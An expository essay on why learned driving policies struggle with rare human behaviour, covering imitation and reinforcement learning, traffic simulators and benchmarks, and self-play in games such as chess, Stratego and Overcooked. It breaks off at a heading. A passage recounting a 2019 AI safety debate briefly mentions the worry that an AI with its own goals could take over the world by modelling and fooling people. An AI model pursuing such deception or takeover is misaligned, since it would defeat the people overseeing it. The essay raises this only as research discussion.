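# Rare human behaviour as a bottleneck for learned driving

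## What a driving policy needs to know about other people

Most of what a driverless car has to avoid hitting moves because a person decided to move. The software that drives the car is increasingly a learned driving policy, a program trained rather than written by hand, which maps what the car senses to how it steers, brakes and accelerates. Driverless cars already operate at scale. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously by October 2026, according to *Apollo World* (2026), a Baidu report on simulated traffic.

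Learned policies handle ordinary traffic well but still fail in uncommon situations. Many of these involve people, such as someone running into the road after a dog, a driver reversing up a slip road, or a police officer waving cars through a red light. These are rare interactions, meaning uncommon situations in which safe driving depends on what a person does, intends or signals. Some researchers think policies fail in them because people are hard to model, while others think anything rare is hard to learn, whether or not people are involved. To judge between these views, it helps to know what information a policy uses and how much it has to represent about people.

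### From sensors to steering

The sensor rig in Baidu's report has ten cameras and four lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), each delivering ten readings a second. Some policies work directly from such readings. Many research policies instead receive a list of objects on a map, which a separate perception program has made from the readings. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give their policy the car's own state, a destination, up to 31 neighbours within 50 metres and up to 128 nearby pieces of road.

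The output is tiny by comparison. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which the policy produces two numbers for a vehicle at each step, an acceleration and a steering angle. A simple physical model of the car converts them into movement, and the cycle repeats.

None of those inputs is labelled "intention". A human model is whatever a system uses to forecast people's movements, infer their intentions or read their signals. It may be a separate module, or it may be spread through the policy's learned parameters, where nobody can locate it.

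### Learning by copying

One way to train a policy is imitation learning, which involves recording people driving and adjusting the policy until it reproduces their actions. The policy picks up human habits this way, including ones that nobody has written down. However, it can drift, as small errors add up and take the car into situations the recordings don't cover.

Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the human expert met. Let a drive last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J stand for the expected total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the guarantee as

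J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If a mistake had no effect on the next situation, the extra term would be only Tε. The second factor of T arises because one mistake can lead to others. If a car strays half a metre towards the kerb at a bend where no recorded driver did, the data contain no correction to copy. The next action is then a guess, which may carry the car further off course, and everything left of the drive can go wrong. With ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in 10,000, the extra term in the bound is 1 for a ten-second scene and 36 for a one-minute drive, which is only six times as long.

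Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The half-trained policy drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When a car is keeping to its lane, u is usually small because a good driver recovers in a second or two, but it is not small when the car has pulled out in front of a lorry. The size of u matters because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on the quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training.

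A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), gives a more encouraging result for imitators trained on the log probability they assign to the expert's action, instead of on a count of hits and misses. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the imitator's family of policies includes the expert's behaviour, the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the drive. So T² is a worst case, and many imitators will do better. Drift is still a problem in practice. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe plain copying as weak in near-collisions and very aggressive merges, where recordings are scarce.

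Recordings of people also often omit why a driver did something, and more careful training on the same data may not fix this. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, give the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle outside the recording vehicle's view. In the data, the car seems to stop for no reason, and a model that copies it may learn to do the same. They trained a second model to score candidate actions against the full scene, and simulated collisions fell by 31.2%.

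### Learning by trial and error

The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Cornelisse and colleagues use a very simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Crashes in a simulator harm no one, so the policy can learn from the dangerous situations that the recordings lack. The other road users can be copies of the policy itself, a method called self-play that became well known through its use in games.

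The reward for driving is hard to specify. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely may get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Nobody knows what reward human drivers are following, if there is one.

Combining the methods is not new. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an earlier paper by Lu, Fu and colleagues at the American robotaxi company Waymo, trained a policy on over 100,000 miles of human driving and added simple penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Failures on the hardest scenes fell by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. Penalties alone worked less well. In one scene, a policy trained without imitation slowed down inside an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Baidu now trains its simulated road users in a similar way. They first copy recordings, then practise from the situations that their own errors produce, and finally learn from penalties.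 The last stage cut their collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%.

### Three jobs for a human model

A driving policy needs to forecast how other people will move. To turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, for example, it must predict where an approaching car will be in three seconds. It can do this without knowing who is driving or why, but it must account for its own influence, since the other driver may brake if it edges forward.

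A driving policy needs to infer what people intend, which their movement alone may not reveal. A woman standing still at the kerb beside a pedestrian crossing may be about to cross or may be waiting for a bus. Her position and speed are the same in both cases, so a forecast based only on movement would be the same too, but a careful driver would stop only if she were about to cross. Evidence of her intention includes which way she faces, whether she has looked at the traffic, and whether there is a bus stop.

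A driving policy needs to interpret people's signals as well as predict their movements. Suppose a worker beside a hole in the road holds up a palm to stop one lane and beckons the car forward, over a solid line and against a red light. His movement is easy to predict because he will stay where he is. It is harder to recognise that the gesture is meant for this car, that he has the authority to make it, and that it overrides the light.

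A system can be very good at one of these jobs and bad at another. This is easy to forget because researchers measure forecasting far more often than the other jobs.

### Two coarse human models

A coarse human model captures only average or simple behaviour. The crudest in common use is constant velocity, which assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. It predicts that a cyclist 20 metres from a junction, travelling at 5 metres per second, will arrive in four seconds, and that the woman standing at the kerb will stay there. Over half a second the model is seldom far wrong, because neither cars nor bodies can change course instantly, but it is much less accurate over longer spans. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports an average error of almost eight metres for this model on eight-second stretches of recorded traffic.

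The Intelligent Driver Model is a good deal cleverer, and still fits on one line. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the acceleration of a driver who is following another car:

dv/dt = a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²)

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

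Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car in front, Δv is the speed at which that gap is closing, and d is the gap the driver would like to have. (T now means a time gap, not the length of a drive.) The remaining symbols describe the driver's temperament, and Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, suggest values for several types of driver.

| Symbol | Meaning | Normal driver | Aggressive driver |
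|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h | 140 km/h |
| T | desired time gap to the car in front | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| s₀ | smallest gap at a standstill | 2 m | 1 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

The term (v/v₀)⁴ makes the driver ease off when approaching the desired speed, and the term (d/s)² makes the driver brake when the gap is too small. A normal driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 60 metres behind a car doing 25 m/s, has a desired gap of 2 + 45 + 44.8, or about 92 metres. The acceleration is 1.4 × (1 − 0.66 − 2.34), or −2.8 m/s², which is firm braking. The aggressive driver's acceleration in the same position is −0.8 m/s², little more than the effect of lifting off the accelerator.

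It is impressive that five numbers can produce recognisably different drivers, but the formula covers only one lane and one other vehicle. It includes no pedestrians, glances or mistakes. Its inventors count it as an advantage that the model "behaves accident-free", and Kesting and colleagues note that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. The model does a narrow kind of forecasting and neither of the other two jobs.

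### What the tests can reveal about people

The easiest test to run needs no simulator. Researchers stop a recording, let the policy plan the next few seconds, and measure how far its path lies from the one the human driver took. Average displacement error is the mean distance along the path, and final displacement error is the distance at its end. *SimWAM* (2026), a system that drives from camera images, uses both on one large set of driving logs. On a Waymo collection of unusual scenes, it also uses a Rater Feedback Score, which is based on human judgements of alternative paths.

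Human judgements help because most situations can be handled well in several ways. If the recorded driver squeezed past a parked van and the policy waits a second longer, the wait adds to its displacement error. This error can even rise as driving becomes safer. Baidu's simulated road users matched the recorded paths best after their second stage of training, with an average error of 0.74 metres over four seconds. The third stage raised the error to 0.78 metres but cut collisions by more than half. This kind of test also cannot reveal drift, because the policy never carries out its plans.

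In log replay, the tested car actually drives, in simulation, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to it. Their behaviour is authentic, including its odd moments, but only as a response to what the original car did. If the tested car does something else, a replayed driver may drive straight into it. Montali and colleagues observe that replay therefore makes people look much more aggressive than they are. To correct for this, researchers separately count at-fault collisions, which are those attributable to the tested car. The correction can be large. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested SMART, a policy trained by imitation, in 10,000 replayed scenes, it had a collision in 4.4% of them and an at-fault collision in 1.6%.

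In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions change what happens next, and in a fuller version the other road users react as well. Baidu tested the driving system from its robotaxis both ways. The system got through 92.32% of ordinary scenes without a collision when traffic was replayed, and 98.94% when traffic reacted. Some of that improvement may come from the caution of the reacting road users, which had themselves been trained with heavy penalties for collisions. In another Baidu experiment, on recordings of dense traffic, the central car's collision rate was 2.1% when the simulated people were at their most conservative and 15.6% when they were at their most aggressive. A closed-loop result therefore depends partly on the human model the testers chose. Rule-based models don't avoid this problem, as Montali and colleagues call traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model overly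 accommodating.

It therefore matters how lifelike the simulated people are, which the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures. Each entry receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. The organisers then check how probable the real outcome was among those versions. The original 2023 rules applied this check to nine quantities, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and distance to the road edge. The realism score is a weighted average of the results, with collisions and road departures counting double. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this score instead of displacement error as its main measure, because the score rewards plausible variety rather than a match with one recorded path.

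The organisers changed the weights and added traffic-light violations in 2025 (*RLFTSim*, 2026), so raw scores from different years are not comparable. On the 2025 scale, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists 0.3985 for constant velocity, the crudest model of human behaviour, and 0.7855 for a leading learned model. Cheating by submitting the real recording scores 0.8330, which is the practical ceiling. Learned models have therefore covered about nine-tenths of the distance from constant velocity to that ceiling. Their scores are now close together. In a comparison by *AutoWorld* (2026), the best entry scores 0.7865 and several others are less than 0.002 behind.

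Modelling people's average movement over eight seconds is close to solved. But the score is averaged over recordings that, as Montali and colleagues concede, include few examples of highly unusual behaviour. They mention distracted drivers, and worry that entrants who filter out collisions are removing those drivers. An entry can therefore score well overall and still get almost every rare interaction wrong. The format also reduces each road user to a box with a position, a heading and a fixed size, so a road worker who beckons and one who leans on a shovel can be represented by the same stationary box.

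## The view that rare human behaviour is the main obstacle

Learned models now come close to reproducing average traffic. If people are still what makes driving hard, the difficulty must come from those whose unusual behaviour doesn't show up in an average. One of the clearest statements of this view comes from a 2019 online discussion that mentioned driving only in passing.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, started the discussion with *Just Imitate Humans?*, which proposed recording a group of people working at a computer, training a program to respond as they would, and running many fast copies of it. Cohen expected the copies to be safe because they would behave like the people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) still defend that claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Cohen also hoped that enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI with goals of its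 own. But if reinforcement learning could reach dangerous abilities with less data and computing power than imitation needed, such an AI could be built before the copies were ready to prevent it.

### An ordering of tasks

Wei Dai, the main critic in the thread, thought they probably would. Dai argued that many tasks don't require an accurate model of people, and that reinforcement learning can get ahead on those without one. Cohen granted part of this and replied by ranking tasks by how detailed a model of people they require. Chess requires none, so reinforcement learning needs far less data and intelligence than imitation does. Driving requires a very coarse one, so reinforcement learning keeps a smaller advantage. Taking over the world, which was their main worry, requires a model of how people reason strategically and how someone might fool them. Cohen thought both methods would have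 to model the clever part of a human being for that task.

Learned driving was still unsolved in 2019, and Cohen described the remaining problem as "the modeling of humans in relatively rare situations". Cohen said this in passing, in an argument about something else, and gave no figures for it. The claim also supported Cohen's position, since reinforcement learning loses its lead wherever it has to model people closely. It is therefore a hypothesis rather than evidence. It is still useful, because it predicts that driving policies will do well where people behave normally and badly where they don't, and that the kind of practice used to master chess will not close the gap.

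### How finely to model people

Another reason Dai favoured reinforcement learning is that a goal-directed agent need only model people in as much detail as its task rewards. An imitator's task is to match the person, and nobody knows which parts of a person it can safely leave out. For instance, many drivers look at their phones at red lights and start late when the light changes. A policy rewarded for arriving unharmed gains nothing by starting late, but an imitator scores worse if it always starts promptly, so training pushes it to reproduce the habit.

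Cohen answered that an imitator has to model people only in the situations they will actually be in, while an agent that chooses among plans also has to model how people would respond to plans it never carries out. When merging into dense traffic, for example, an imitator has to predict what a human driver would do at that gap. A planner that compares edging forward, waiting and giving up has to predict the other driver's reaction to all three, and a recording will show at most one of those reactions.

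In *an architecture for life*, George Hotz (geohot, 2021), a programmer whose company sells driver-assistance devices, calls the behaviour of other agents the hardest part of any driving simulator. The company's simulator used log replay, which cannot show how other agents would react if the car drove differently, but Hotz still preferred it to traffic invented for a game engine.

Dai also worried that an imitator would waste effort on human quirks. Cohen instead expected an imperfect imitator to get the quirks wrong and the important things right, because the task at hand determines most of what people do. This seems correct for ordinary driving but is much less convincing for rare interactions, because imitation learning weights a mistake by how often it occurs and hardly at all by its consequences. Suppose a hand signal matters in one recorded second out of 100,000. A policy that ignores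 every hand signal then loses at most a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is less than it might lose by starting at green lights more promptly than people do.

Reinforcement learning weighs mistakes by their consequences, since a crash carries the same penalty however unusual its cause. But the policy can only learn from crashes that happen in the simulator. If no simulated officer ever signals to the car, the policy is never penalised for ignoring such a signal. The two methods therefore neglect rare interactions for different reasons, which supports Cohen's hypothesis better than Cohen's own arguments do.

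### The argument in steps

Put together, the case looks something like this:

1. A car without a driver must handle rare interactions about as well as a careful person does.
2. In ordinary traffic a coarse human model is good enough, and learned driving policies already have one.
3. In a rare interaction, the right action depends on something about a person that a coarse human model leaves out.
4. Recordings contain too few rare interactions to teach a finer model, and simulators contain only the behaviour that their builders or their training put there.
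5. The difficulties that don't involve people are smaller, or are giving way faster.
6. So the main remaining obstacle is to model people in rare situations.

Interactions that are rare for one driver come up often across a large fleet, so it is reasonable to expect its cars to handle them. Someone who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would meet a once-in-a-million-kilometres event about once in 67 years. Over the 390 million kilometres that Baidu's robotaxis have driven, the same event would have come up about 390 times.

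The argument's weakest claim is that other difficulties are smaller. Nothing in the thread supports it, and without it the argument shows only that people are an obstacle, not the main one. A mattress on a motorway and a flooded underpass are also rare, dangerous, and scarce in recordings, but neither has intentions. If policies fail as often per encounter with these hazards as with rare human behaviour, then the problem is rarity in general, and human behaviour is only one example of it.

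The claim about simulators is also open to dispute, because simulated road users that learn by trial and error can do things that nobody programmed or recorded. However, they may not come up with the particular odd things that people do. They seem unlikely to discover a police officer's hand signals, for example, because the meaning of those signals depends on custom.

### A harmless error and a harmful one

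The claims about coarse human models are easier to check, because the arithmetic for simple cases is short. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), two seconds (27.8 metres) behind another. Its policy predicts that the car in front will keep its speed, and it replans ten times a second. If the driver in front now brakes at 3 m/s², the forecast of that car's position one second ahead is wrong by ½ × 3 × 1², or 1.5 metres.

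That is about a twentieth of the gap, and the policy can detect the error in less than a second. After half a second, the car in front is going 1.5 metres per second slower than forecast. If the car behind starts to brake equally hard at that moment, the delay reduces the gap by 13.9 × 0.5, or 6.9 metres, and the two cars stop 21 metres apart. The final gap is the same if both brake at 8 m/s², so the human model's failure to predict the braking hardly matters in either case.

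A police officer standing in a junction might wave the car through a red light. The policy forecasts that the officer will stay in the same spot and that the cars on the cross street will stay behind their line. Both forecasts have a displacement error of zero, but the policy still waits when it should go. Replanning cannot help, because it corrects a plan when events depart from the forecast, and here they don't, so the policy makes the same mistake 300 times in half a minute. If the light were green and the officer raised a palm to stop the car, a policy that attended only to the light would drive into the junction.

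In other cases the error becomes visible too late. With half a second's delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop. If the woman at the kerb steps out when the car is 15 metres away, it hits her at about 29 km/h, however often it replans. To avoid hitting her, or to hit her more slowly, the policy would have had to slow down earlier, while her position and speed still gave no sign that she would move. A coarse model of human behaviour is therefore good enough when its mistakes become visible in time for the car to act on them. Following another car at a sensible distance meets that condition almost by definition. Many encounters with pedestrians don't, and a misread gesture may never produce a visible error.

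One objection to the officer example is that it has little to do with modelling people. The policy has not learned that a police officer's signals override traffic lights, which it could in principle learn from a highway code. Cohen's phrase is broad enough to cover interpreting signals as well as predicting movement, and the view is strongest in this broad sense. However, if "modelling people" includes everything a person might mean, almost any hard case with a person in it will count in the view's favour.

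### Asking a person instead

A car that cannot work out what someone wants might ask for help. Cohen's design for an imitator includes a rule for when to do so. The program holds many candidate models of the person it imitates, each with a probability. Before acting, it calculates the expected shift in those probabilities from seeing what the person would do. It measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the expected shift is larger than a threshold ε, the program hands the decision to the person. In familiar situations the models make similar predictions, so the expected shift is small and the program acts alone.

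Robotaxi companies use a similar idea called remote assistance, in which human staff advise a driverless car when it asks for help. The timing of these requests is important. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) discusses a related scheme in which people supply the answer at randomly chosen times. That may work for training on ordinary questions, but on the road, random selection would almost never pick out a rare interaction.

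Cohen's rule would flag a rare situation for human help only if the candidate models made different predictions about it. At the red light, some of them would have to treat the officer's wave as permission to go. If every candidate with a significant probability treats a red light as an order to stop, the program calculates that a human driver's input would add no information, so it waits with high confidence. The program therefore needs some understanding of what the officer might mean before it will ask for help, and learned drivers have little of that understanding.

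### Driving as a social activity

Other writers reach a similar view by treating traffic as a continuous negotiation, in which people read each other and expect others to read them. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended bystanders against a proposal to train them to behave differently. A news story had quoted Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and prominent supporter of driverless cars, on whether a car could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could at a crossing. For pogo sticks on the highway, he proposed working with governments to "ask people to be lawful and considerate".

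Brooks claimed not to believe that Ng had said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". He wrote that driverless cars were supposed to fit into roads as they are and end most traffic deaths. If everyone would change their behaviour on request, governments could ask them to immediately and save the roughly 35,000 people who died each year on American roads, without any new cars. But people still drive drunk even though it is already illegal.

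Brooks's other evidence came from railways, where driverless trains had been running for decades. A train cannot steer and meets no oncoming traffic, so driving one is about as simple as driving can be. Even so, airports put glass walls and doors between passengers and the track. A reader pointed out that the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway stop at open platforms. Brooks replied that each train carries a staff member who works the doors, and that passenger access is "the trickiest part on trains". The comparison is imperfect, because a train also takes much longer to stop than a car. But it does suggest that engineers could automate the driving but not the handling of the public, so they either walled people off or kept staff on board to deal with them.

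Another of Brooks's readers stated the view almost exactly as Cohen would a year later. This reader wrote that the hardest obstacle is how the car can anticipate what others will do, rather than generalisation, and that driving in Naples takes different social skills from driving in Berlin or Delhi. Brooks agreed completely about the driving styles but did not address which obstacle was hardest. He found Cambridgeport, a neighbourhood in Massachusetts, quite unlike San Francisco, and San Francisco unlike Mountain View. The two Californian cities had many driverless test cars at the time, but Brooks had never seen one in Cambridgeport.

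Whether a behaviour is rare depends on where the data were collected. A way of entering a junction that is common in Naples is rare in data from elsewhere, and the remedy is to collect data in Naples. Human drivers face a similar problem. One of Brooks's readers, who had been driving for 35 years, learned to watch for pedestrians in Las Vegas after a near miss, but found the habit of little use in San Francisco.

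Video studies raise a more serious difficulty for Cohen's ordering because they find problems in everyday traffic. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined publicly posted videos of Waymo and Tesla cars driving themselves. They focused on yielding, where two road users settle who goes first, and found cars that failed to yield to others and cars that failed to go when others yielded to them. A human driver who slows near a junction is often inviting someone else to go. A policy may slow because two of its plans score about equally well, but the driver opposite sees the same invitation and starts to move. The policy then picks a plan and moves too, and both stop.

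If such muddles are common, a coarse human model is not quite good enough even for ordinary traffic. They mostly cause delay and frustration, however, because both parties are moving slowly and watching each other. Rare behaviour is probably still the main obstacle to safety, but driving well around other people requires a better model of ordinary behaviour than this view assumes.

### When the cars change the people

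Driverless cars also give people reasons to behave in ways that they never did around human drivers. Consider a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of an approaching car. Let g be the benefit of crossing now, p the chance that the car fails to stop, and L the loss if it hits. Stepping out is worthwhile, in a cold-blooded sense, when

g > p × L

With a human driver, p is uncertain because the driver may be distracted, drunk or angry. If people learn that a driverless car nearly always stops, and their estimate of p falls to a hundredth of what it was, a benefit a hundred times smaller is enough for them to step out. Someone who would once have stepped out only to catch the last bus may do it to save a few seconds, or to see whether the car stops. Others block the cars on purpose. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

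Bystanders are adapting to driverless cars without help from the government, although not always in the lawful and considerate way that Ng had in mind. Recordings made before the cars arrived could not have captured this, because the people in them were dealing with human drivers. The new behaviour may also change. geohot makes a related point about the people inside the car, whose decisions to take over the wheel could serve as a penalty in training. Those decisions change as the driving policy changes, so a program that predicted them would need frequent updates.

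The shortage of recordings should be temporary for the more common kinds of new behaviour, because a fleet that people test and block every week soon has plenty of examples. But the fleet still lacks a human response it can copy. A human driver who found a traffic cone on the bonnet would get out and remove it, which a driverless car cannot do.

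## How games were mastered without a model of people

Cohen's ranking put chess at the bottom because a chess program needs no model of people. This is true but rather odd, since the difficulty of a chess game comes from an opponent who is trying to win. Chess programs can do without such a model partly because of how they learn and partly because of a property of chess that driving lacks.

### Playing against a copy

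In self-play, one learner supplies the moves for every side. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, without any human games. Its training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability p for each legal move, along with a value v that estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At the start the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are guesswork.
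2. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore many continuations. It tries promising moves more often than poor ones, and the share of tries that each move receives gives a better set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both White and Black in this way until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and later games use the adjusted network.

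The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the last term discourages large ones.

The formula doesn't describe an opponent. To look ahead, the program uses its own network to predict the other side's replies. These predictions are very good during training, because the opponent is that same network. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the learner faces a beginner at first and a master later.

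AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It also independently discovered each of the 12 openings that people play most often online. Presumably both arrived at these openings because the rules of chess make them good. There is no reason to expect such agreement where people's habits are arbitrary.

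### What an equilibrium guarantees

Human players don't play like copies of AlphaZero, so its predictions about them are often wrong. This does little harm because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value V. If u(x, y) is the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies x and y, then

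max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows the strategy and responds in the most damaging way. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. A pair of strategies that achieves both is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least V on average against any opponent, human or not.

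In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then scores s − p on average, paper scores r − s, and scissors scores p − r. These add up to zero whatever the opponent does, so a player who picks each option with probability 1/3 averages zero, which is the value of the game.

In a zero-sum game, a player can avoid losing on average without a model of people, but a model can help the player win by more. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, always playing paper wins an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, while the equilibrium strategy averages zero. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player who always picks paper loses every round.

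Self-play can fail to find an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always chose the best reply to its latest copy would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. Designers deal with this by also training the learner against older versions of itself, averaging over past strategies, or limiting how much each update can change the policy.

### Opponents with something to hide

In chess both players see the whole board. A game in which the opponent has hidden information is a harder test, because the program has to infer something it cannot observe about a person.

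Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play it. The program played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though that figure counts 3,140 games that people abandoned. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won any games.

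The board wargame Stratego has far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars. Its belief network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The network learned this from the program's games against itself, in which the true arrangement was recorded.

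Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he had time to look for weaknesses and could expect them to remain. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Its beliefs about hidden pieces were based entirely on its own play, not Niemeijer's, but a strategy close to equilibrium doesn't depend on predicting a particular opponent correctly.

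Such results require less and less computing power. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Which side to pass on

Suppose instead that two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each driver must keep left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they block each other and each scores 0.

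| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Policy keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a self-play learner keeps left with probability q. When it plays against a copy of itself, keeping left scores q on average and keeping right scores 1 − q. If q starts at 0.51, keeping left scores slightly higher, so training increases q, which raises the average score for keeping left further. The learner ends up always keeping left and gets a perfect score with its copy. If q had started at 0.49, the learner would have ended up always keeping right, also with a perfect score.

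Each outcome is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate that succeed only if everyone follows the same one. A learner that has learned to drive on the left scores 1 with British drivers and 0 with French ones. If training is equally likely to settle on either side, the score with British drivers averages a half over many training runs, but the policy from any single run scores either 1 or 0. Further self-play doesn't help, because the learner already gets the highest possible score when it plays with itself.

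In a two-player zero-sum game, two training runs can reach different equilibria without harm, because an equilibrium strategy from one run does just as well against an equilibrium strategy from the other. In the passing game, however, strategies from two such runs may score zero when paired. A driver can guarantee an average score of a half by tossing a coin at every meeting, but that is far too low for safe driving.

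The effect of misjudging another player also differs between competitive and cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* with two small games in which a program plans for a perfect player and then meets a person who makes a mistake. The mistake raises the program's payoff from an expected 3 to 7 in the competitive game, and lowers it from an expected 8 to 1 in the cooperative game.

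Driving is both cooperative and competitive, because drivers all want to avoid a crash but compete over who goes first. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore warn that self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but "alien". Worst-case planning, as in chess, would not work either, because a car that assumed every other driver was trying to hit it would never drive at all.

### Making soup with strangers

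Carroll and colleagues tested whether self-play fails with human partners in practice. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. The game had five kitchens, most designed to make coordination difficult. In one, called Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and get in each other's way unless they go in the same direction.

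The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They used imitation learning to build a human model from each half, one for use in training and the other to stand in for a person in tests. They then compared programs trained by self-play with programs trained by reinforcement learning alongside the first model.

The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even a plain imitator, while the programs trained with a human model came closer to the best achievable score. A conventional planner that calculated near-optimal joint plans had the same trouble as the self-play programs, apparently because it planned for a partner who moves faster than people do. The problem is therefore the assumption that the partner will act like the program itself, whether or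 not the program learned that assumption.

The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of program. The programs trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning how the programs behaved. In Coordination Ring, for instance, self-play programs usually circulated in only one direction. They kept bumping into anyone going the other way until that person gave in.

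The researchers raised a rival explanation. The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped simply by exposing the learner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that training one agent across many kitchens might recover much of the lost performance without human data.

Later work gives this idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In Coordination Ring, it scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. The study also found that the convention ordinary self-play would have produced worked well in only half of the moments when the right action depended on the partner's convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combined varied partners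 with varied kitchens. In tests with 73 people, who each played with six programs, its method did better than the existing ones.

Practice with varied partners can therefore replace some human data, but only when there is time to see what a partner is doing and adjust. A cook who meets someone coming the other way can turn round and lose only a second or two. In the passing game, both drivers choose at once, and practice with every possible partner would not reveal which side this one will take. Real roads fall between these two cases. An oncoming driver's position usually shows which side they have chosen, but a self-driving car has to interpret a raised palm correctly the first time.

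### Finding allies in Diplomacy

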